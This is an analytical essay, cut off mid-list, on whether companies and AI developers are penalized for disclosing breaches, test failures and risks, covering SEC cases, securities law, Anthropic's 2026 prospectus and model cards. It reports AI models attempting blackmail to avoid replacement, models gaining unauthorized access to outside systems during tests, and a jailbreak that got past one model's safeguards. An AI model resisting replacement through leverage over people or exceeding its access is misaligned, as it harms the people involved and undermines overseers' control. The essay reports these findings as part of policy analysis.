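In October 2024, four technology companies that had used SolarWinds' software settled SEC charges over how they had described hacks connected with that software. None admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

| Company | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk | Two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data | $4 million |
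| Avaya | Hackers had accessed a limited number of emails | They had also accessed at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
| Check Point | Described the risk of intrusions in generic terms | The intrusion it knew about | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Announced the attack and gave several details | What kind of code hackers stole, and how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

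Unisys paid the most, partly because the SEC also found fault with its procedures for deciding what to disclose. Concealing more was at least sometimes more expensive. But Mimecast had told the public about its breach and paid only $5,000 less than Check Point, which hadn't mentioned its own. A lawyer comparing these two penalties would find it hard to argue that a partial admission is safer than a generic warning.

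Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the agency was second-guessing companies over details that didn't matter to investors, and that other companies would respond by filling their announcements with trivia. In this way, punishing omissions can lead companies to disclose more without telling investors much more.

We can't tell from four settlements whether companies that disclosed something did worse than companies that said nothing. The charges came from an investigation of companies that the hack might have affected, so the SEC could also find victims that had said nothing. About 100 companies were seriously affected, and only four paid. Some of the others weren't listed on a stock market and didn't have to report publicly to investors, and others may have judged correctly that their losses were too small to matter. A few may have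 avoided charges because they hid the hack more successfully.

The sums were also modest for a company of this size. A million dollars is probably less than it would spend on lawyers during a long investigation.

### The Uber conviction

The harshest personal consequence fell on an executive who hid a breach. In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had taken its data, which turned out to include records of 57 million passengers and drivers and the license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating Uber's security after a 2014 breach.

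Sullivan didn't tell the FTC about the new breach. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers for finding flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely said they hadn't taken any data. A new chief executive made the breach public a year later, and in October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony.

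Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison, but he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. The judge warned that the next person in the same position should expect to go to prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia over the breach and the delay in reporting it, about 21 times the four technology companies' combined payments to the SEC. Uber avoided federal criminal charges, and prosecutors gave weight to the new management's decision to investigate and disclose the breach. So disclosure helped even after a year of concealment, though the company disclosed the breach only under a chief executive who hadn't been involved in hiding it.

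Sullivan's conviction depended on unusual facts, above all an open federal investigation into the very subject he was hiding. Most companies that keep a breach quiet aren't under investigation at the time, and neither of the laws he broke requires companies to announce every hack. Uber's case also became famous because the breach was exposed, and successful concealments don't lead to convictions. It would therefore be too simple to conclude from this case that hiding a breach is now more dangerous than reporting one.

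### What share prices show about withheld attacks

For a large company, the stock market's reaction can easily outweigh a regulator's fine. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared how much companies' share values fell after attacks they disclosed themselves and after attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed.

Share values fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% for withheld attacks in the month they were discovered. A company worth $10 billion would lose about $70 million in the first case and $360 million in the second.

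At first sight this is a strong argument for honesty. But even if the figures applied to the same attack, silence would be cheaper on average if p, the chance that someone else reveals the attack, were low enough:

p < 0.7 / 3.6 ≈ 19%.

The figures also come from different attacks. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. If they are right, part of the bigger fall would have happened even if the company had announced the attack itself. Suppose a severe attack would cost a company 3% of its value if the company disclosed it and 3.6% if an outsider did. Silence would then be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above 83%. The extra loss for hiding an attack may therefore matter less to the decision when the attack is more severe.

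Amir and colleagues also used the two market reactions and a model of voluntary disclosure to estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. By then the share price has presumably fallen somewhat on suspicion alone, so confirming the attack lowers it by less.

The study's main limitation is that it can't include attacks that remain secret. If most withheld attacks stay hidden, the average cost of withholding is far below 3.6%. Investors may also have learned something else about a company in the same month, and a share price doesn't reflect all of a company's losses, such as the cost of lawsuits years later if investors underestimated it. The study is stronger evidence that companies withhold their worst attacks than that investors punish them for it.

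### Which rules make a report costly

Fines account for little of the burden of reporting a breach. A hospital that reports a large breach is very unlikely to be fined, but however well it behaved, its name will automatically appear on a public list and the agency that enforces the privacy law will examine its security. Investigating only serious or suspicious cases would make honest reporting less burdensome and free investigators to look for unreported breaches.

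Public disclosure is harder to give up. CIRCIA can limit the harm that reporting does to a company because CISA will keep the reports confidential, but a patient whose records are for sale needs to know. A regime can partly resolve this conflict by asking for a short public notice and a detailed confidential account of what went wrong. The public notice will still attract lawsuits, but it won't give plaintiffs the company's detailed account. States that require AI developers to report incidents must also decide what to publish and what to keep confidential.

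Protecting companies that report incidents isn't enough if those that stay silent face little risk. By the self-reporting condition given earlier, a company that CISA is very unlikely to catch does better not to report, even if reporting would do it little harm. CISA could detect more unreported incidents by checking insurance claims, ransom payments and data that hackers post online.

Accuracy rules can make early reports especially risky. A company will get some things wrong in the first days of an attack, and a regulator that later compares its report with the investigators' final findings will nearly always find an omission. The SolarWinds ruling gave companies some leeway for this, but the Mimecast settlement suggested that a company could disclose a breach, leave out some details and pay about as much as one that hadn't disclosed its breach.

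## Risk factors and warnings in securities filings

Unisys paid the largest SEC penalty of the four companies that played down the SolarWinds hack. Its risk factors, the passages of a securities filing that warn investors of what could go wrong, had described cyberattacks as something that might happen. For about ten years, American companies included these warnings in their annual reports voluntarily, in return for legal protection. Most have been required to include them since 2005, so it is possible to compare what companies admit under the two systems.

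### From a reward to a requirement

Until Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in December 1995, American companies wrote risk factors mainly when they offered shares to the public. Lawmakers worried that shareholder lawsuits discouraged managers from making forecasts, so they created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A company is not liable to shareholders for a forecast that turns out wrong if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and accompanies it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong.

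Suppose a company predicts 20% growth and warns that a single customer accounts for 40% of its sales. If that customer leaves and sales collapse, the warning protects the company from liability for the forecast. The company doesn't have to list every risk, or even the one that ends up making the forecast wrong. But courts have refused to protect forecasts when the warnings were cursory, stayed the same while the risks changed, or couldn't be understood by an average investor.

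In December 2005 the SEC required companies to list risk factors in their annual reports, under Item 1A, with quarterly updates if the risks change materially. The smallest companies are exempt. The SEC asked for plain English and told companies to avoid boilerplate that could apply to any company, but it didn't specify which risks to cover.

### Who warned investors before they had to

Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies that had a high risk of facing a securities fraud lawsuit with companies that had a low risk. In the 2014 working paper, Nelson and Pritchard describe a sample of annual reports from 1996 to 2010, which covers both the voluntary and the mandatory period. They used three measures of how meaningful the warnings were:

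- the number of words
- how closely the text resembled the previous year's
- the Fog index, a readability score based on the length of sentences and the share of long words.

While the warnings were voluntary, the companies most likely to face a lawsuit wrote more of them, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. Once the SEC required risk factors, the low-risk companies improved on all three measures and the two groups became more alike, though the high-risk companies still wrote significantly more.

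The companies with the most to fear from lawsuits disclosed the most about their risks because Congress had made warnings a legal defense, so the threat of lawsuits did not simply discourage candor. The safe harbor did little for companies that had little fear of lawsuits, and Nelson and Pritchard conclude that these companies gave no meaningful warnings until the SEC required them. A safe harbor for AI developers would probably also appeal mostly to those who expected to need it.

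The voluntary warnings were also informative. Among high-risk companies, those that wrote more than expected had shares that were more volatile the following year and moved more with the overall market. During the voluntary period, warnings from high-risk companies were significantly more informative about these outcomes than warnings from low-risk ones. After the 2005 mandate, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The sample includes the 2008 financial crisis, when nearly every company had more to warn about, so the mandate may not fully explain the convergence.

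A study summarized by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022) found that companies that began disclosing risk factors only because of the 2005 rule went on to issue more forward-looking statements, which remained voluntary. Their managers apparently saw less danger of a lawsuit once the warnings were on file. In Franke and Simons's model, by contrast, a mandate crowds out voluntary disclosure. Here the two kinds of disclosure complement each other, since a required warning makes a voluntary forecast safer.

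Companies that disclose voluntarily may not get full credit for information that others are required to disclose. In 2008 the SEC exempted companies worth less than $75 million from certain disclosures, but some continued to make them. According to a study that Nelson and Pritchard cite, shares of the companies that continued still became harder to trade, though less so than shares of those that stopped. Investors seem to have valued the obligation as well as the information, perhaps because a company that discloses voluntarily can stop when the news gets worse.

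### Do warnings attract lawsuits and letters?

Companies that expect to be sued have a reason to warn investors, so warnings and lawsuits will tend to occur together even if no warning ever caused a lawsuit. In a 2005 study of early warnings about disappointing earnings, Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu tried to separate the two effects by jointly estimating how litigation risk affects disclosure and how disclosure affects litigation. They found no evidence that disclosure triggers lawsuits, and some evidence that it deters certain types.

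Warning early can help a company because it limits how many people buy shares at too high a price. Suppose bad news would lower the share price by $5, and new investors buy a million shares a day. Those investors overpay by $300 million if the company waits 60 days to disclose the news, but by $100 million if it waits 20 days. The smaller loss makes a lawsuit less attractive to the lawyers who would bring it.

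But poor earnings become public at the end of the quarter whatever the company does, so a manager who warns investors early only changes when they find out. A manager who knows about a security hole or a dangerous test result may be able to keep it secret permanently. The study is therefore much less reassuring about news that might stay secret than about news that will come out anyway.

Warnings can also draw comment letters, in which SEC staff ask a company to explain or improve part of a filing. Answering takes time and legal fees, but a letter isn't a sanction. In a 2018 study of letters about risk factors, Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker found that companies that received no letter changed their own risk factors more the following year if the SEC had written to the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

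This study tested how letters affect other companies, not whether companies that warn investors more get more letters. Still, the SEC's ongoing complaint is that risk factors are generic, and a company can address that only by being more specific. The letters also seem to spread the burden across companies, since rivals that the SEC hasn't contacted revise their warnings too.

### Why silence can be safer than a partial admission

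Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, treats silence very differently from telling part of the truth. The Supreme Court confirmed this in April 2024 in a case about Macquarie Infrastructure, whose subsidiary stored fuel oil. An international rule was about to restrict high-sulfur fuel in ships, and Moab Partners, an investor, alleged that Macquarie had hidden how much of its storage business depended on that fuel.

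Moab argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to discuss the problem, since Item 303 tells companies to describe trends they know about. The justices ruled unanimously that leaving out such information wasn't enough for a private lawsuit under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5. According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), that part of the rule covers half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead by what they leave out. It doesn't cover pure omissions, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes in *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"* as silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. In the theory of unraveling, by contrast, silence always has a meaning, because the audience assumes the worst.

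The Supreme Court's ruling in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* left some ways to pursue a silent company. According to the decision's summary, investors can still sue if an omission makes another of the company's statements misleading, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. The justices didn't decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 might cover pure omissions.

An example shows how the distinction can favor silence. A company has had a failure that would reduce its value by $100 million if investors knew everything. Whatever the company withholds has a 60% chance of coming out later. If it does come out and the company is liable for withholding it, the company must pay damages equal to the loss it concealed. The company can say nothing, admit half the problem in a way that makes the failure sound minor, or tell investors everything.

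| What the company discloses | Expected cost if silence is lawful | Expected cost if the company has a duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $120 million |
| Half | $110 million | $110 million |
| Everything | $100 million | $100 million |

The half-truth costs $50 million immediately, plus a 60% chance of losing another $50 million and paying $50 million in damages. When silence is lawful, the half-truth is the most expensive choice, and full disclosure costs $40 million more than silence. An enforceable duty to disclose adds damages to the cost of silence, which makes full disclosure the cheapest choice.

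The duty works here only because discovery is fairly likely. If the chance of discovery were 40%, silence would cost $80 million on average, which is still less than disclosure would cost. The two cost the same at 50%, and that break-even point rises if damages are smaller. After Macquarie, a duty that exists only in the SEC's rules also depends on the SEC's willingness to enforce it, because shareholders can't sue over the silence alone.

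### Warnings about things that have already happened

A listed company has to publish risk factors, so in practice it can't stay completely silent about a serious risk. If it warns that hackers could steal customers' data when they already have, the warning may be a half-truth. Two cases against technology companies centered on this problem.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside app developers for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would probably bring immediate attention from regulators and comparisons with Facebook, which was then in a scandal over its users' data. Google did not disclose the flaw, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the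 flaw that October.

In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states let shareholders pursue a claim that those reports were misleading, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle. The memo is unusually direct evidence that a company weighed a disclosure penalty and chose silence. It also suggests that Google's staff expected the penalty to depend on timing, because a scandal at a rival had increased interest in this sort of failure. The settlement was less than 0.1% of Alphabet's 2018 market value, so it's far from clear that Google would decide differently another time.

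Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it had known since 2015 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC accused it of presenting a real event as hypothetical, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle in 2019 without admitting the charge. That was 25 times what Unisys later paid over a similar charge. The same appeals court let shareholders' claims against Facebook proceed in 2023. Facebook took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it.

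The law still varies by region. In 2015 another federal appeals court, in Cincinnati, reasoned that risk factors warn about the future and that nobody should take them to mean that nothing has gone wrong yet. The western court's stricter view matters more for AI because that court covers California.

Under the stricter view, a duty to publish warnings partly closes the gap between silence and half-truth, because a company has to discuss its main risks and what it says has to be consistent with what it knows. However, a company can comply by writing that such incidents "have occurred and may occur again" without describing any of them. That wording is probably accurate enough to defeat a lawsuit, but investors learn almost nothing from it because it is true of nearly every large company.

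### Candor toward the SEC

A company can also be open with the regulator rather than the public. In a 2012 study of companies that had corrected, or "restated", their published accounts, Rebecca Files found that those that cooperated with the SEC, for example by commissioning an independent investigation, were more likely to be sanctioned. But cooperation and forthright disclosure were associated with smaller fines.

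Files suggested that cooperation may help the SEC build a case it could not have brought otherwise. If so, whether a company gains from cooperating depends on costs other than the fine. Suppose cooperation raises the chance of a sanction from 10% to 15% and halves the fine from $10 million to $5 million. The expected fine falls from $1 million to $750,000. But if any sanction also brings $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, the total expected cost rises from $2 million to $2.25 million, so the company is better off not cooperating.

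Other explanations are possible, such as companies cooperating most readily when the evidence against them is already strong. Every company in the study had also publicly admitted an accounting error, so the results concern what companies do after a problem is known, not what happens to a company that reports a problem nobody suspects.

David Solomon and Eugene Soltes came closer to an ideal test of a disclosure penalty. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, and companies generally don't have to announce one before it becomes a legal proceeding. Solomon and Soltes obtained data on both disclosed and undisclosed financial fraud investigations, so they could compare companies that told investors with companies that did not, in cases where the SEC brought no charges.

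Shares of the companies that disclosed underperformed those of the silent companies by roughly 13% over the year after the investigation began. For a company worth $10 billion, that is about $1.3 billion, far more than most of the fines discussed so far. Amir, Levi and Livne found a fall of only 0.7% after companies disclosed their own cyberattacks. An attack is over, or nearly so, when a company announces it, whereas during an investigation investors have to guess what the SEC might find.

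Both groups had attracted the same kind of suspicion and neither faced charges, so this comparison controls for conduct better than most. But companies may disclose an investigation when it is more serious, when they expect it to leak or when they have other bad news to explain, and any of these could lower the share price. Leaving out cases that ended in charges also makes silence look better than it would to managers, who don't know at the outset how an investigation will end. Still, these biases would have to be large to explain the entire 13% gap.

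As in Dye's model, investors had no reason to assume the worst of every company that stayed silent, since most companies aren't under investigation.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026. A company going public has to include risk factors, so Anthropic could choose only how much to say about them. Risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

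Length is a poor measure of candor, though. Mills gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company not known for warning of catastrophe. When Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, it was a simpler business than Anthropic is now. A company with more risks should also have more to write, and raw counts of incidents are misleading for the same reason.

The content is more unusual. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also said its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its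 developer's) could undermine that research.

Some of the warnings describe events that had already happened. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. It also said it had delayed training a new model for over a month to improve its protection against theft, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". After the Alphabet and Facebook cases, a careful securities lawyer would insist on including the words "have been".

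In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger because Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mills, however, calls the filing an unusually candid warning. Both could be right, since Anthropic may have said far more about the danger than other companies do, but less than its own staff believe.

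### Did Anthropic expect to suffer for its openness?

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that its positions on AI safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also foresaw enforcement that similarly placed rivals might not face, and possibly worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions. Anthropic said it expected to keep speaking out. It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents about consumer protection and product safety.

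This is weak evidence of a disclosure penalty, though it reads like a company predicting one for itself. Companies list anything that might plausibly go wrong, because they rarely get into trouble for warning too much. The warning also mainly concerned Anthropic's opinions and lobbying, not disclosures about its models. Its biggest dispute with the federal government, over the Pentagon labeling it a supply chain risk, began when it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. According to Nolan, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against it unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Neither ruling shows what happens to a company that discloses a failed test.

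Investors weren't noticeably put off by the warnings. Anthropic (2026) announced that the shares were priced at $83 on November 18. At that price, the company's own share of the sale comes to about $79 billion before fees. We can't know what the shares would have sold for with fewer warnings. Most buyers had presumably heard the company's views on catastrophic risk long before the filing, in which case repeating them would have had little effect on the price. The details of the security tests were a better measure of investors' tolerance, but they appeared in the same document as the company's finances, so nobody can isolate their effect on the price.

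### How much legal protection the warnings give

Anthropic's warnings protect it less than the same words would protect an established company in its annual report. Congress excluded initial public offerings from the 1995 safe harbor, presumably because investors know least about companies selling shares for the first time. Anthropic must instead rely on an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which a specific warning can make an investor's reliance on a forecast unreasonable. The doctrine doesn't protect false statements about the past or present.

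Leaving something out is also riskier in an offering. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 covers registration statements such as Anthropic's and makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that the rules require, even if the omission didn't make anything else misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

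If an omitted fact came out and lowered Anthropic's share price from $83 to $75, buyers could claim up to $8 a share, or about $7.8 billion across the 980 million shares in the offering. Anthropic could reduce this amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Describing an embarrassing test in the risk factors exposes the company to much less liability, because investors who bought after reading about it can't easily claim that the company hid it.

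This probably explains much of the filing's frankness about past incidents, but not why SpaceX needed only 38 pages under the same law. The warnings also don't protect Anthropic from everyone who might sue. Almazora notes that the company expects product liability and failure-to-warn claims over harm from its models. Warning shareholders doesn't warn the people who use the product, and a plaintiff in such a case could quote the prospectus to show that Anthropic knew of a danger.

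Now that Anthropic is a public company, the ordinary rules apply to its later reports. It can use the 1995 safe harbor for new forecasts, and it must update its risk factors when they change materially. But shareholders suing over an omission from those reports will generally need to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A developer that stays private doesn't have to publish risk factors, so if its model broke out of its tests in the same way, it wouldn't have to disclose that in a securities filing.

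## Model cards and safety reports from frontier AI developers

Most frontier developers, including privately held ones, publish some information about their models' risks, usually in a model card. In 2025, when no American law yet required this, the documentation released with new models ranged from nothing to more than a hundred pages. Because of this variation, we can examine what happened to the developers that published long reports.

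### From two pages to more than a hundred

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented in January 2019. They worried that a model could look accurate on average while failing particular groups of people. For example, if a model that analyzes faces is right 95% of the time for 900 of its users and 70% of the time for the other 100, its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which hides the lower accuracy for the smaller group. They asked developers to report results separately for each group, in a document of one or two pages that also covered the model's intended uses, data and known limits.

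OpenAI expanded the format in March 2023 with a 60-page system card for GPT-4, which described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and computing power from the accompanying technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders were learning less about how developers built their models, even as they learned more about the risks.

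A system card from one of the more thorough developers now typically contains:

- scores on standard tests of ability
- tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research
- figures on how often it refuses harmful requests, and on how well its safeguards resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past them)
- an assessment of whether it lies, sabotages work or behaves differently when it suspects a test
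- findings from outside testers
- the developer's decision about which safeguards its own safety framework requires.

Anthropic also publishes separate risk reports, which argue from the evidence how much danger its models pose. For a report on sabotage risk, it gave the evaluation group METR internal documents and answered its questions, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

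Readers can rarely check the results in these documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies tend to disclose their tests of capabilities and risks but reveal little about their methods, and that few results are reproducible. Companies also say little about whether the test questions appeared in the training data, which would inflate a model's score.

### Who published what, and when

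The same index gives a rough ranking of the main American developers. The table sets their scores beside one release each from 2025.

| Developer | Index score (of 100) | Release | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude Opus 4, May | About 120 pages, same day |
| Google | 41 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | Six pages, 22 days later |
| OpenAI | 35 | GPT-4.1, April | No system card |
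| Meta | 31 | Llama 4, April | Short card, same day |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 4, July | Model card, six weeks later |

Not all of these releases are typical. OpenAI published system cards on time for o3 and GPT-5, its more important models that year, and said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Google said its March release was experimental and followed the six-page card with a longer document at the end of April. Meta's card gave the computing time and estimated carbon emissions from training Llama 4, which most rivals don't disclose, but described its tests for dangerous abilities without giving results.

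The scores also cover much more than risk, including training data and how people use the models. IBM scored 95, though it isn't generally regarded as a leader in frontier AI. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but companies didn't necessarily become that much less open, because the 2025 edition used different indicators and added several secretive companies.

All five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ranked in the middle. The index suggests that big companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, a developer benefits from publishing a respectable model card but gains little more by making it excellent.

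Developers that published late got bad press but suffered little else. In August 2025, about sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking safety promises it made at an international summit in Seoul. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. But xAI hadn't published the results.

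Five days after Grok 4 came out, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The two sides had presumably negotiated most of it before the launch, so the contract doesn't show that the Pentagon considered the missing model card and decided it was unimportant. But it's hard to find any sale or government privilege that xAI lost by not publishing one.

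### The blackmail test in the Claude Opus 4 card

Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4, published on May 22, 2025, contained one of the best-known findings in any such document. In a test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another model, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Testers had designed the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or try blackmail. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

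News organizations around the world covered the result, often with headlines that left out how contrived the scenario was. The card also reported that the model, given broad access and told to act boldly, might alert the police or the press if a user appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. Some programmers said they wouldn't want to use a model that could report them.

A month later, Anthropic published a study that tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models behaved much alike, which makes this about as close as the AI industry comes to a comparison of developers with the same conduct but different disclosure. For a month the public heard only about Claude, because Anthropic had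 run the test and published the result, so Anthropic was penalized for disclosing, at least in press coverage.

Publishing the result doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much money. The company said its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. Demand for its coding tools explains most of that growth, and sales might have grown faster without the headlines, but any commercial damage was small by comparison. No regulator appears to have taken action against Anthropic over the result.

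Anthropic also used the finding in a policy debate. In June 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opened a New York Times essay with the blackmail scenario, then argued for a national transparency standard and against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban a few weeks later, though the ban had many other opponents.

The political backlash came later and is harder to tie to any one document. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, published an essay about his fears, drawing partly on a later system card. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded by accusing the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks objected mainly to Anthropic's support for regulation, which the company could have dropped while still publishing its test results.

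### Why Anthropic had to withdraw two models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both models used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either one without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both offline for everyone. On June 26, the government approved Mythos's return for some American organizations, and Fable came back on July 1.

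Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to the public. Did those warnings prompt the order?

The public record doesn't show that they did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Officials' accounts point to a jailbreak that someone else had found. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers discovered a way past Fable's safeguards and notified Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they told him to raise it with the Treasury secretary.

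An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the Commerce Department acted because of the claimed jailbreak, after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Anthropic's side disputes this. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source there said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and didn't explain the threat.

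On either account, Amazon reported the flaw, so Anthropic couldn't have avoided the order by keeping quiet about it.

I think the earlier warnings probably made the jailbreak look worse than it was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested on the exploit, including two from OpenAI and one from China, could write it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but security experts also told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

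The government didn't order any of those other models offline. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider them national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. So officials were apparently less worried about what Amazon had extracted than about what else the model could do, and much of what they knew about that came from Anthropic.

But officials would have known that Mythos was unusually good at hacking even if Anthropic had published nothing. Anthropic had coordinated the release of the first Mythos model with national security agencies, and a US official said the government ran its own tests of the jailbreak. Without the publications, the public would have known less, and there might have been less pressure on the administration to act.

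One admission seems to have hurt Anthropic. When it launched Fable, it said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. An official later complained, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The official may have meant something more specific, but if the complaint was about the general risk, it applied to every developer, including those that hadn't mentioned the risk.

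The administration had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The two had already fought over military uses of Anthropic's models. After the government approved a list of organizations allowed to use Mythos, Anthropic added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan summarize. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for export controls before Fable came out. Given these other reasons, nobody can say how much the published warnings contributed.

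### Did OpenAI escape?

If the government was singling Anthropic out, it did so for only two weeks. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's announcement as the answer to whether Anthropic was being singled out.

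OpenAI was still treated better, since delaying a launch does less damage than recalling a product customers already use. Timing may explain the difference, because by late June OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and could plan around it. The government has since completed a framework for such releases but has not published it, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. If the framework applies to every leading developer, any extra burden Anthropic bore in June should shrink.

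Getting the models back also came at a price. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to some new models, too. And it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, which would rate them on four things:

- how much they add to what existing tools can do
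- how many kinds of attack they work for
- how easily someone could turn them into a real attack
- how easily someone could find them.

Amazon's discovery would score low on the first. A scale like this could make disclosing a jailbreak less risky, because officials would have a better basis for judging the jailbreak than the developer's reputation.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing new models. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), opens with recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. It then turns to the companies' own predictions of catastrophe, and tells the court that the companies are "not wrong". Every defendant gets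 a quotation:

- OpenAI: Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world
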